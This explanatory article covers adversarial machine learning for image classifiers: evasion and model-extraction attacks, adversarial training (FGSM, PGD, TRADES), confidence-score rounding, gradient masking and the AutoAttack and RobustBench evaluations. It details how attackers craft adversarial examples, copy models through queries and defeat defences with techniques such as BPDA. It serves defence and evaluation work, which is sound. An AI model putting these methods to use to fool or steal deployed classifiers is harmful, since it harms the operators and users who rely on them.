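# Adversarial training and rounded confidence scores as defences: how they work and where they fail

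## The two attacks and the two defences

Adversarial training and confidence-score rounding are two ways to defend a machine-learning model against people who can send it inputs. In adversarial training, developers train the model on inputs they have deliberately altered to make it err, so that such inputs fool it less often after deployment. In rounding, the operator returns the model's confidence scores (the probabilities it reports for each possible answer) with fewer digits than the model computed, hoping to make the model harder for outsiders to copy.

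Both defences belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the way models learn from data. Two American reference works supply much of its vocabulary. *ATLAS* (2020) catalogues attacks on AI systems and countermeasures, and the non-profit research organisation MITRE updates it several times a year. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the taxonomy of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

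A company might train an image classifier to spot weapons in photographs and sell access to it. An online marketplace sends a seller's photograph to the company's query interface, pays a small fee, and gets back a label and a confidence score for each class. For a photograph of a pistol, it might get the label "firearm" with scores of 0.91374218 for firearm, 0.05210943 for knife, 0.02817766 for toy and 0.00597073 for anything else.

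Behind those scores lie four raw numbers, the logits. The classifier turns the logits *z* into scores *p* with the softmax function,

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

which makes every score positive and makes the scores add up to 1. The conversion hides only the overall level of the logits, because the logarithm of the ratio of two scores equals the difference between their logits. From the figures above, any customer can work out that the firearm logit exceeds the knife logit by ln(0.91374218 / 0.05210943), or about 2.864. Where a model has only two classes, this difference is the log of the odds.

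Two kinds of attacker might want to abuse the interface. A gun seller who wants a pistol to pass as a toy would attempt an evasion attack, and a rival firm that wants an equally good classifier without the expense of building one would attempt model extraction.

### Evasion attacks and threat models

In an evasion attack, someone feeds a model already in use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets them wrong. Evasion leaves the model unchanged, unlike poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. The idea is older than deep learning, and researchers had shown by 2004 that linear spam filters were vulnerable to it. Vassilev and colleagues date the now standard method to 2013, when two groups independently used a model's own gradients to find the alterations.

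Whether an attack counts as a success depends on how much the attacker may change. If the gun seller swaps the photograph for one of a teddy bear and the classifier answers "toy", nobody has fooled anything. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), the largest change to an input that they assume the attacker will make. If *x* is the original image and *x* + δ the altered one, the size of δ must not exceed ε. Two measures of size dominate the literature:

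- The max norm of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The Euclidean norm of δ is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.

On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a max-norm budget of 8 lets the seller change every pixel value in the picture by up to 8, which few viewers would notice. A Euclidean budget limits the total size of the change instead, so the seller can change a small patch a lot or the whole image slightly.

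The budget makes experiments comparable, but real attackers have no reason to stay within it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, without optimising anything. Cropping a logo changes it by far more than any small max-norm budget allows. MITRE, which catalogues the same case, adds that pages with altered logos got past the component that looks for imitations of known brands, although other parts of the system still flagged them.

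The budget is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, may change and may query. An attacker with white-box access knows the whole system, including its architecture and parameters. An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and read the outputs, and knows little or nothing else. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between gray-box, for example knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

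White-box access makes evasion much easier. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient of its error with respect to every pixel, which shows which way to change each one, then take a small step and repeat. Few outsiders have this access to a commercial model, but researchers assume it anyway, mainly to test how a system performs in the worst case.

Black-box attackers have to get the same information by querying the model. With confidence scores, they can change the image slightly and estimate the gradient from how the scores move. Under label-only access, where the interface returns only the predicted class, they can still move along the boundary between two classes, keeping the steps that leave the label wrong. Recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Attackers can also build their own model, craft adversarial examples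 against it with white-box methods, and send them to the target model. These examples often work there too, since models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries.

### Extraction and its three goals

Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or its parameters by querying it. In the form MITRE describes, the attacker sends many inputs, saves the answers, and uses them as labels to train a separate model offline. The rival firm would send the weapons classifier many photographs and pay for each answer, but would pay nothing once it had its own model. The model it queries is the target model, and the model it trains is the copy. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on commercial services in 2016.

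*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts the motives for extracting a model into theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants the value of the model without the cost of designing and training it. An attacker on reconnaissance wants a copy to study before attacking the original by other means, such as evasion, and so needs a different kind of copy from the thief.

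A thief mostly cares about accuracy, the probability that the copy's label for an input is correct. An attacker doing reconnaissance needs fidelity, the probability that the copy's label matches the target model's label, right or wrong. The two measures can differ when the target makes mistakes. Suppose the weapons classifier labels 90 of 100 test photographs correctly. A copy that labels all 100 correctly has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of only 90%. A copy that repeats every answer, including the ten errors, has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. The rival would prefer the first copy, but the gun seller would prefer the second because the seller needs to know about the classifier's errors.

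Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. A copy can agree with the target on nearly all ordinary photographs but disagree on slightly altered ones, which are the ones that matter to an attacker preparing adversarial examples.

The most demanding goal is to recover the model's exact parameters. This is impossible for most neural networks, because many different sets of parameters produce identical answers. For example, a neuron might multiply its input by 2, replace negative results with zero, and multiply the result by 3. Changing the 2 to 4 and the 3 to 1.5 gives the same output for every input, so an attacker can't distinguish the two versions with any number of queries. The realistic goal is functional equivalence, which means a copy that agrees with the target on all possible inputs, even if its internal scaling or the order of its neurons differs.

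Even that can be infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues constructed two-layer networks of width 3*k* that an attacker needs roughly *p* to the power *k* queries to extract, where *p* is the number of values each input feature can take. These networks output zero on all but a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and the attacker has to find one of those inputs by chance. With 8-bit pixels, *p* is 256, so a network 30 neurons wide can require about 10²⁴ queries.

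Vassilev and colleagues write that Jagielski's team proved functionally equivalent extraction to be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is likely to exist. The proof is actually about a different task, checking whether two networks with known weights behave identically. It also concerns the worst case, so an operator should not take too much comfort from it. The paper by Jagielski's team includes a practical attack that recovers the weights of ordinary two-layer networks from their answers, provided that those answers come in double precision, or about 16 significant digits. The number of digits an interface returns can therefore matter a good deal.

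### What each defence changes, and who recommends it

Adversarial training changes the weapons classifier's parameters but not its interface, which still returns eight digits. While the classifier is learning, its developers generate adversarial examples against it, attach the correct labels and train on them. They hope to gain robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. They usually lose some clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Because the protection lies in the parameters, it is meant to hold even against an attacker with white-box access.

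Rounding changes only what the interface returns, not the parameters. At two decimal places, the scores for the pistol become 0.91, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. The label is still "firearm", so rounding does not affect a marketplace that only wants to block weapons. The rival loses some information, because the gap between the firearm and knife logits now appears to be 2.901 instead of 2.864, and the gap between firearm and "anything else" appears to be 4.511 instead of 5.031. The operator hopes such errors will force the rival to buy more queries or settle for a worse copy. Rounding does nothing against someone who already has the parameters, and it does not correct wrong labels.

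MITRE recommends both defences. The July 2026 release of ATLAS lists adversarial training under "Predictive AI Model Hardening", as a countermeasure to evasion. Rounding comes under "Predictive AI Output Obfuscation", where MITRE advises operators to limit outputs to what the application needs and, depending on the use, to withhold scores or reduce their precision. MITRE lists output obfuscation as a countermeasure to extraction and to black-box optimisation of adversarial examples, so it credits rounding with some effect on evasion. It does not list hardening as a countermeasure to extraction.

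The advice on rounding lacks detail. MITRE lists the same four suggestions for five different attack techniques. One is to reduce the precision of numerical outputs, but MITRE doesn't specify how many digits to keep.

In the March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list adversarial training among three classes of defence against evasion that have proved resilient, alongside randomized smoothing (classifying many noisy versions of an input and taking the most likely answer) and formal verification (mathematically proving properties of the network). They also warn that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers clean accuracy. They do not include rounding in their examples of defences against extraction, which are limits on queries, detection of suspicious queries, and architectures that leak less through side channels such as a chip's electromagnetic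 emissions. They caution that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around these defences.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, takes a position closer to MITRE's. Its *Input threats* includes a control called "obscure confidence", reasoning that many attacks depend on detailed output. That reasoning doesn't apply to attackers who can work on the same or a similar model elsewhere.

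### Why the attacker must know about the defence

An official recommendation does not guarantee that a defence works. MITRE's hardening entry still includes defensive distillation, in which developers train a model on the softened confidence scores of an earlier one, although Vassilev and colleagues note that an attack by Carlini and Wagner has been effective against it. Many defences in the field have followed the same pattern, in which researchers show that existing attacks fail against a new defence and someone then designs an attack that defeats it.

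An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's parameters; a customer can learn about the rounding by noticing that every score has two decimal places. If the gun seller tries an ordinary score-based attack on the rounded interface, the attack changes a few pixels slightly and measures how the scores change. With only two decimals, many small changes to the pixels have no visible effect on the scores, and the attack stalls. A seller who knows about the rounding will make larger changes until a digit changes, or will ignore the scores and switch to a method that needs only labels. A tester who tried only the first attack would therefore wrongly conclude that rounding prevents evasion.

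Several defences against white-box attacks failed because they only made the model's gradients useless to an attacker. This stopped the standard methods but did not make the model any more reliable near the original images. The attacks worked again once researchers computed gradients with a smooth approximation in place of the step that blocked them. Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences, each time after studying how the defence worked. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that developers must test defences against strong adaptive attacks. MITRE asks for such tests in its entry on cleaning up inputs before classification, but not in its entries on hardening or output obfuscation.

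A published figure for robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound. It is the share of inputs that the model still classified correctly under the attacks the testers tried, and a better attack can only lower it. Experiments on rounding have the same weakness. If rounding confidence scores to two decimal places leads to worse copies of a model, that result holds for the extraction method the researchers used, and an attacker may use a different one.

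## How adversarial training works

### The worst case for a linear classifier

To train a model on the altered inputs that harm it most, developers first have to find those inputs. This is hard for a neural network, but for a linear classifier anyone can do it by hand. A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

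It gives one answer when the score *s* is positive and the other when *s* is negative.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights 1, −2 and 0.5, and gives an input a score of 1.0. An attacker with a max-norm budget of ε can change each feature by at most ε in either direction, and wants to push the score below zero. Each feature contributes to the score separately, so the attacker can choose each change independently. Lowering the first feature by ε reduces the score by ε, raising the second by the same amount reduces it by 2ε, and lowering the third reduces it by 0.5ε. The total reduction is 3.5ε, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

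With a budget of 0.2, the score falls by 0.7 to 0.3 and the answer stays the same. With a budget of 0.3, it falls by 1.05 to −0.05 and the answer changes. No other alteration within the budget lowers the score more, so the threshold for this input is exactly 1.0 / 3.5, or about 0.286.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples exist mainly because small changes to many features add up. If a linear classifier has *n* features and its weights have an average size of *m*, changing each feature by at most ε can move the score by up to ε*mn*, which grows with the number of features. Random changes mostly cancel out. If all the weights have the same size, moving each feature up or down by ε at random typically shifts the score by only about ε*m*√*n*. An image of a handwritten digit with 28 × 28 pixels has 784 features,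 so the worst-case change moves the score about 28 times as far as a typical random one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% wrong. When they changed every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, it got 99% wrong.

Because the worst case has a formula, developers can train a linear classifier against it without searching for anything. Ordinary logistic regression, with the label *y* written as +1 or −1, minimises the loss ln(1 + exp(−*ys*)). The adversarial version adds the most that the attacker can gain:

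ln(1 + exp(−*ys* + ε(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|))).

If the correct label for the input above is +1, the loss is 0.313 with no attacker, 0.554 at a budget of 0.2 and 0.718 at a budget of 0.3.

The extra term changes which features the classifier relies on. Making a weight larger helps only if its feature leans towards the correct class by more than ε, averaged over the training inputs that are hardest to classify. Training pushes the weights of weaker features towards zero, even if those features were useful on unaltered inputs, which is one way adversarial training can lower clean accuracy.

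### The min-max objective

Neural networks have no such formula for the worst case. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore stated the goal of training as an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ].

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- *L* is the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class *y*. The weapons classifier gave the pistol a firearm score of 0.91, for a loss of 0.09. If an altered photograph brought that score down to 0.20, the loss would be 1.61.
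- *S* is the set of changes that the attacker may make, such as every change within a max-norm budget of 8.
- "Max over δ" stands for the attacker, who picks the change in *S* that gives the highest loss on this photograph.
- E is the average over the photographs and labels that the classifier will meet. In practice, developers average over their training set.
- "Min over θ" stands for the developers, who choose the parameters θ that make the average as low as possible.

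The attacker chooses an alteration in response to the classifier's current parameters, which developers keep changing during training. An alteration that fooled the classifier an hour ago may do nothing now, while a different one works. Developers therefore have to generate new adversarial examples as the model changes, rather than reuse one batch made at the start.

The label *y* stays the same whatever the attacker does, so the objective makes sense only if none of the changes in *S* alters the correct answer. Mądry and colleagues give an extreme case where this condition fails. An attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label correctly.

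If developers could solve the problem exactly and get the loss close to zero, no attack within the budget, including those not yet invented, would work on the inputs they averaged over. The inner maximum makes the problem hard to solve exactly.

### Searching for the worst input

Goodfellow and colleagues assumed that a neural network behaves almost linearly close to any given input. In that case the attacker should do the same as with the linear classifier, and move every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Their fast gradient sign method does this in one step:

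1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel of *x*.
2. Keep only the sign of each gradient, +1 or −1.
3. Add ε times that sign to each pixel.

As a formula, *x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*)). For logistic regression the result is exactly the worst case.

Goodfellow and colleagues then trained networks on handwritten digits, giving equal weight to the loss on the original images and the loss on altered versions. At a budget of 0.25, a network without this training misclassified 89.4% of one-step adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% for an adversarially trained one. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same size. Those networks still misclassified between 86% and 91% of the adversarial examples, which is consistent with the linear arithmetic.

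The one-step method can miss the worst case when the loss is curved. Suppose the loss on a photograph rises until one pixel value has increased by 3, then falls. The gradient at the original photograph is positive for that pixel, so the one-step method raises the value by the full 8 and passes the peak, and the loss there may be lower than at the start. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds significantly more of this bending along the one-step direction than along a random direction. Mądry and colleagues found that the one-step method did nearly as well as a longer search when the budget was small. At large budgets, networks trained on one-step examples learned to resist those examples but had no resistance to a longer search.

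Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. They trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. One training step on one photograph went as follows:

1. Start at random, by adding a random amount between −8 and 8 to each pixel value.
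2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel of the current altered photograph.
3. Move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the budget, by setting any pixel value more than 8 from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat the gradient, the move and the projection until there have been seven moves.
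6. Compute the gradient of the loss on the final altered photograph with respect to the model's parameters, and change the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The search can be written as *x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*))), where α is the step size and Π is the projection. A pixel value that was originally 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105, two upward moves of 2 take it to 107 and then 109, and the projection sets it back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next move takes it to 106. Seven moves of 2 add up to 14, so the search can cross most of the permitted range from any starting point. One random start per photograph is enough during training because each photograph is used many times, with a new start each time.

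The last step treats the altered photograph as ordinary training data with the correct label attached. Changing the parameters also changes which alteration is worst, so it isn't obvious that this should work. Mądry and colleagues justify it with Danskin's theorem. For smooth functions, the theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst point also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet its conditions, because they contain functions with sharp corners and the search finds the worst point only approximately. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments by Mądry and colleagues. The method takes extra computing time because each of the seven moves needs its own gradient calculation before the parameters change.

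### TRADES

The min-max objective uses one number, the loss on the altered input, to penalise two faults. A model may misclassify the original photograph, or it may classify the original correctly but misclassify a nearby version. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) showed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that the error rate under attack is the sum of the error rate on clean inputs and the boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes. If the weapons classifier gets 90 of 100 photographs right, and an attacker can change its answer on 35 of those 90, the clean error is 10%, the boundary error is 35% and the error under attack is 45%.

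Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

min over θ of E[ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β · max over *x*′ of *L*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) ].

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's confidence scores for the original input, and *x*′ is any input within the budget. The accuracy term, *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*), is the ordinary loss on the original input. The stability penalty is the largest difference the attacker can create between the scores for the original input and those for an altered one. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much the penalty counts.

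Developers usually measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) presents TRADES in this form. The divergence is the sum over classes of *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ), where *p* is the model's scores on the original input and *q* its scores on the altered one. It is zero when *p* and *q* are identical. Some versions swap *p* and *q*. Suppose a two-class model gives a pistol 0.9 for "weapon" and the worst altered version gets 0.6. The accuracy term is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, and the penalty is 0.226. The total loss is 0.332 with β at 1 and 1.463 with β at 6.

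The stability penalty doesn't use the correct label. If the model classifies a photograph of a knife as a toy, the penalty pushes it to classify every nearby version of the photograph the same way, and only the accuracy term can correct the mistake. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can therefore apply the penalty to unlabelled photographs.

TRADES uses PGD for its inner search, but Zhang and colleagues add a tiny amount of random noise to the original photograph before the first move. Without the noise, the two sets of scores would be identical, so the penalty would be at its minimum, its gradient would be zero, and the search would have no direction to follow.

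They also measured the effect of the weight by training the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacking each one with 20 steps of PGD, at a budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8 out of 255):

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

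As β rises, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6. On handwritten digits, clean accuracy hardly changed over the same range, probably because the task is easier.

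Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which inputs lie along a line and the correct class switches every ε. A classifier that learns this pattern perfectly makes no errors on clean inputs, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker can always move an input into a strip of the other class. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is right half the time, with or without an attacker. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as β approaches zero and towards the constant one as β grows.

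With a larger network and the same 20-step attack, TRADES had higher robust accuracy than the plain min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues' network had 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy. TRADES had 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy with β at 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% with β at 6.

### Why training carries no guarantee

Both objectives contain a maximum that developers can only approximate. The search returns one permitted alteration, whose loss cannot exceed the true maximum. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. This bound can fall while the true worst-case loss stays high, whereas a low upper bound would guarantee a low true loss.

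Suppose a careless search on the linear classifier altered the first two features and overlooked the third. At a budget of 0.3 it would take 0.9 off the score, leaving 0.1, and the developers would conclude that the input was safe, although the true worst case is −0.05. They could catch this mistake by checking the formula, but there is no such formula for a neural network.

To find out how much their search was missing, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The searches ended at many different alterations, but the losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is good evidence that more restarts of the same search won't find much, though they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

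A stronger search also lowered the measured robustness of their own network for handwritten digits. The same network classified 95.6% of images correctly under the one-step attack, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. Zhang and colleagues got a smaller drop, from 56.61% to 56.43%, when they raised the number of steps against their CIFAR-10 model from 20 to 1,000. Extra steps stop strengthening the attack fairly quickly, though a different kind of search may still do better.

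### Certified defences

Certified defences replace the search with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. The linear classifier has such a proof for free, since its score of 1.0 guarantees the answer up to a max-norm change of 0.286. For neural networks, the main approaches are these:

- **Formal verification** gives the network and the budget to a solver, which looks for a counterexample or proves that none exists. The problem is NP-complete for common networks, so practical verifiers solve an easier version and sometimes return no answer.
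- **Randomised smoothing**, the vote over noisy copies of the input, comes with a tight guarantee under the Euclidean norm, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved. The operator has to estimate the vote by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with high probability, and every classification takes many runs of the model.
- **Lipschitz-bounded networks** limit how fast the logits can change as the input changes. If the logits, taken together, can move no further than the input does in Euclidean distance, the answer is safe up to the gap between the top two logits divided by √2. For the pistol, with its gap of 2.864, that would be about 2.03. An ordinary network could have the same gap and still change its answer after a far smaller alteration.

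A certificate guarantees that a model's answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write that certified models often run much more slowly, or do worse against known attacks, than adversarially trained ones. An operator therefore has to choose between a model with a proof of stability and one without a proof that usually has higher measured robust accuracy.

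### What the strongest current recipes use

The strongest training methods for image classifiers still follow the 2017 and 2019 designs, using TRADES as the objective and a short PGD search inside it. The training data has changed most. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added images from a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn noise into pictures. They built on earlier work with a weaker generator and used no outside photographs.

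Huang and colleagues follow this recipe on CIFAR-10 with up to 50 million generated images. They use a budget of 8, ten search steps of size 2, β set to 5, and a running average of the model's parameters. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they start from a model that has already learned general visual features, halve the budget to 4, and use only three search steps with β set to 10. They also add a third term to the loss that pulls the classifier's internal representation of the altered image towards the diffusion model's representation of the original. In their main comparisons, this raised both clean and robust accuracy by between half a point and about two points.

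The best weight depends on the model and the data. For *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images. Raising the weight β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by about two points and did not improve robust accuracy, which peaked at β = 3. The share of generated images mattered far more. In shorter training runs, robust accuracy under a 40-step attack rose from 56.85% with no generated images to 73.77% when they made up 90% of the mix.

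Recipes also differ in training length and optimiser. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes four ImageNet models trained at a budget of 4. Three had 300 passes through the data with heavy random cropping, recolouring and similar changes to the images, while the fourth had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser.

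## How much robustness adversarial training gives, and how it is measured

Robust accuracy is measured as the share of test images for which an attack fails to find a small change that makes the model misclassify them. The attack may fail because the model is stable near those images, or because something kept the search from working. Both raise the measured accuracy, and researchers have often mistaken a stalled search for a strong defence.

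### Gradient masking

A search usually stalls because of gradient masking, which means the model's gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples. Suppose the company behind the weapons classifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying a photograph. If a pixel's original value is 100, an attacker who changes it to 101 or 104 still gets 100 after rounding. Small changes have no effect, so the gradient for that pixel is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. A tester who runs PGD will record an excellent robust accuracy. But an attacker who changes the pixel to 106 gets 110 after rounding, a bigger change than the budget of 8 was supposed to allow.

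To get past this step, the attacker runs the classifier normally, conversion included, but leaves the conversion out when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still points in a useful direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker can do the same for any other step that blocks the gradient, replacing it with a smooth function only when computing the gradient.

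Athalye and his co-authors tested nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. The designers of all nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, keeping to the threat model that each paper had set. They found gradients blocked in several ways and had an answer to each:

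- Where a processing step has no usable gradient, as with the coarsened pixels, they used BPDA.
- Where the defence makes random changes to the input or the network, a gradient from one random draw is unreliable, so they averaged the gradient over many draws.
- Where the defence runs a long computation before classifying, such as cleaning the image with a generative model, the gradient can shrink to nothing or blow up on the way back. They approximated the long computation with BPDA, or rewrote the problem so that the attack didn't have to pass through it.

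One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and thought that attacking over many more random choices would be computationally impossible. An attack that averaged the gradients over random choices reduced the accuracy to zero. Another defence, which cleaned images with a generative model, fell from a claimed 46% accuracy to 9%.

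The new attacks did not contradict the original claims for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% robust accuracy at a budget of about 8. The attacks also did not contradict the claims for a variant that trains on examples made against an earlier network, but its claimed robust accuracy was much lower, at about 15% for half that budget.

Masked gradients can also weaken adversarial training. Thermometer encoding, another of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues cut that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The developers had trained their network against a comparatively weak search, and it had learned to resist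 only that search.

A tester can notice gradient masking without knowing what causes it. An attacker who has the parameters should do at least as well as one who lacks them, so a black-box attack that beats the white-box one is a sign of masking. Adversarial examples made on a different network cut the thermometer model's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack had cut it only to 80%. A one-step attack should not beat a many-step one, and random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient search found none. With an unlimited perturbation budget, any attack should succeed every time, because the attacker can replace the whole image.

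### AutoAttack

PGD can also overestimate robustness even when a defence wasn't designed to block it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many such failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

The trouble with the loss is its dependence on the scale of the logits. Its gradient with respect to the image is

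(*p*ᵧ − 1)∇*z*ᵧ + Σ *p*ᵢ∇*z*ᵢ,

where *y* is the correct class and the sum runs over the other classes. For the pistol, the firearm logit is 2.864 above the knife logit. If the developers multiply every logit by 100, the classifier gives the same label to every photograph, but the gap becomes 286 and the probability of "knife" drops below 10⁻¹²⁰. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores that as zero and stores the firearm probability as exactly 1. Every term in the gradient is then zero, and PGD stops at its starting point.

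Croce and Hein therefore designed a loss that ignores scale, the difference of logits ratio:

−(*z*ᵧ − the largest other logit) / (the largest logit − the third largest).

For the pistol this is −2.864 / 3.479, or −0.823, and multiplying the logits by 100 leaves it unchanged. The ratio rises to zero as the image approaches the boundary with another class and becomes positive once the label is wrong. On one published CIFAR-10 model, their search left 89.48% robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss and none with the new loss.

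They also made the step size adjust automatically. With a budget of 8, their version of PGD starts with steps of 16, large enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on, at shorter and shorter intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.

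AutoAttack combines this search with two older attacks:

1. The self-adjusting PGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. The same search with a version of the ratio loss that aims at a chosen wrong class, for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, which makes random changes, checks their effect on the scores and uses no gradients at all, for up to 5,000 queries.

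Four attacks run in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. The settings are the same for every model, so a defence's designer can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with no random component. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One model's robust accuracy fell from the reported 66.9% to 26.93%. For the one model where AutoAttack did not give a lower figure, its result was within 0.03 points of that from a search that used far more computation.

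Adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and TRADES fell from 56.43% to 53.08%. Extra PGD steps had barely lowered the TRADES figure, so nearly all of its drop came from the change in search method. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench and its leaderboards

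AutoAttack gave the field a common test, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) built a public leaderboard around it. To enter, developers must publish a paper and supply the trained model, and the organisers run the evaluation. They accept only models with generally non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the classifier, because AutoAttack is unreliable on other models. The budgets under the max norm are 8 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4 for ImageNet. A separate leaderboard uses Euclidean budgets. None of these scores measures robustness to cropping or other changes outside the stated norm.

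Two features deal with cases where AutoAttack is too weak. The software issues a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The first model to trigger the warning had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and 30 random restarts of Square Attack lowered this to 7.40%. The leaderboard also has a "best known" column for the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained with any attack.

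In early April 2026, the RobustBench page for CIFAR-10 had the model of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in first place. A selection from the CIFAR leaderboards shows how far adversarial training has come:

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
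| CIFAR-10 | Min-max objective (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
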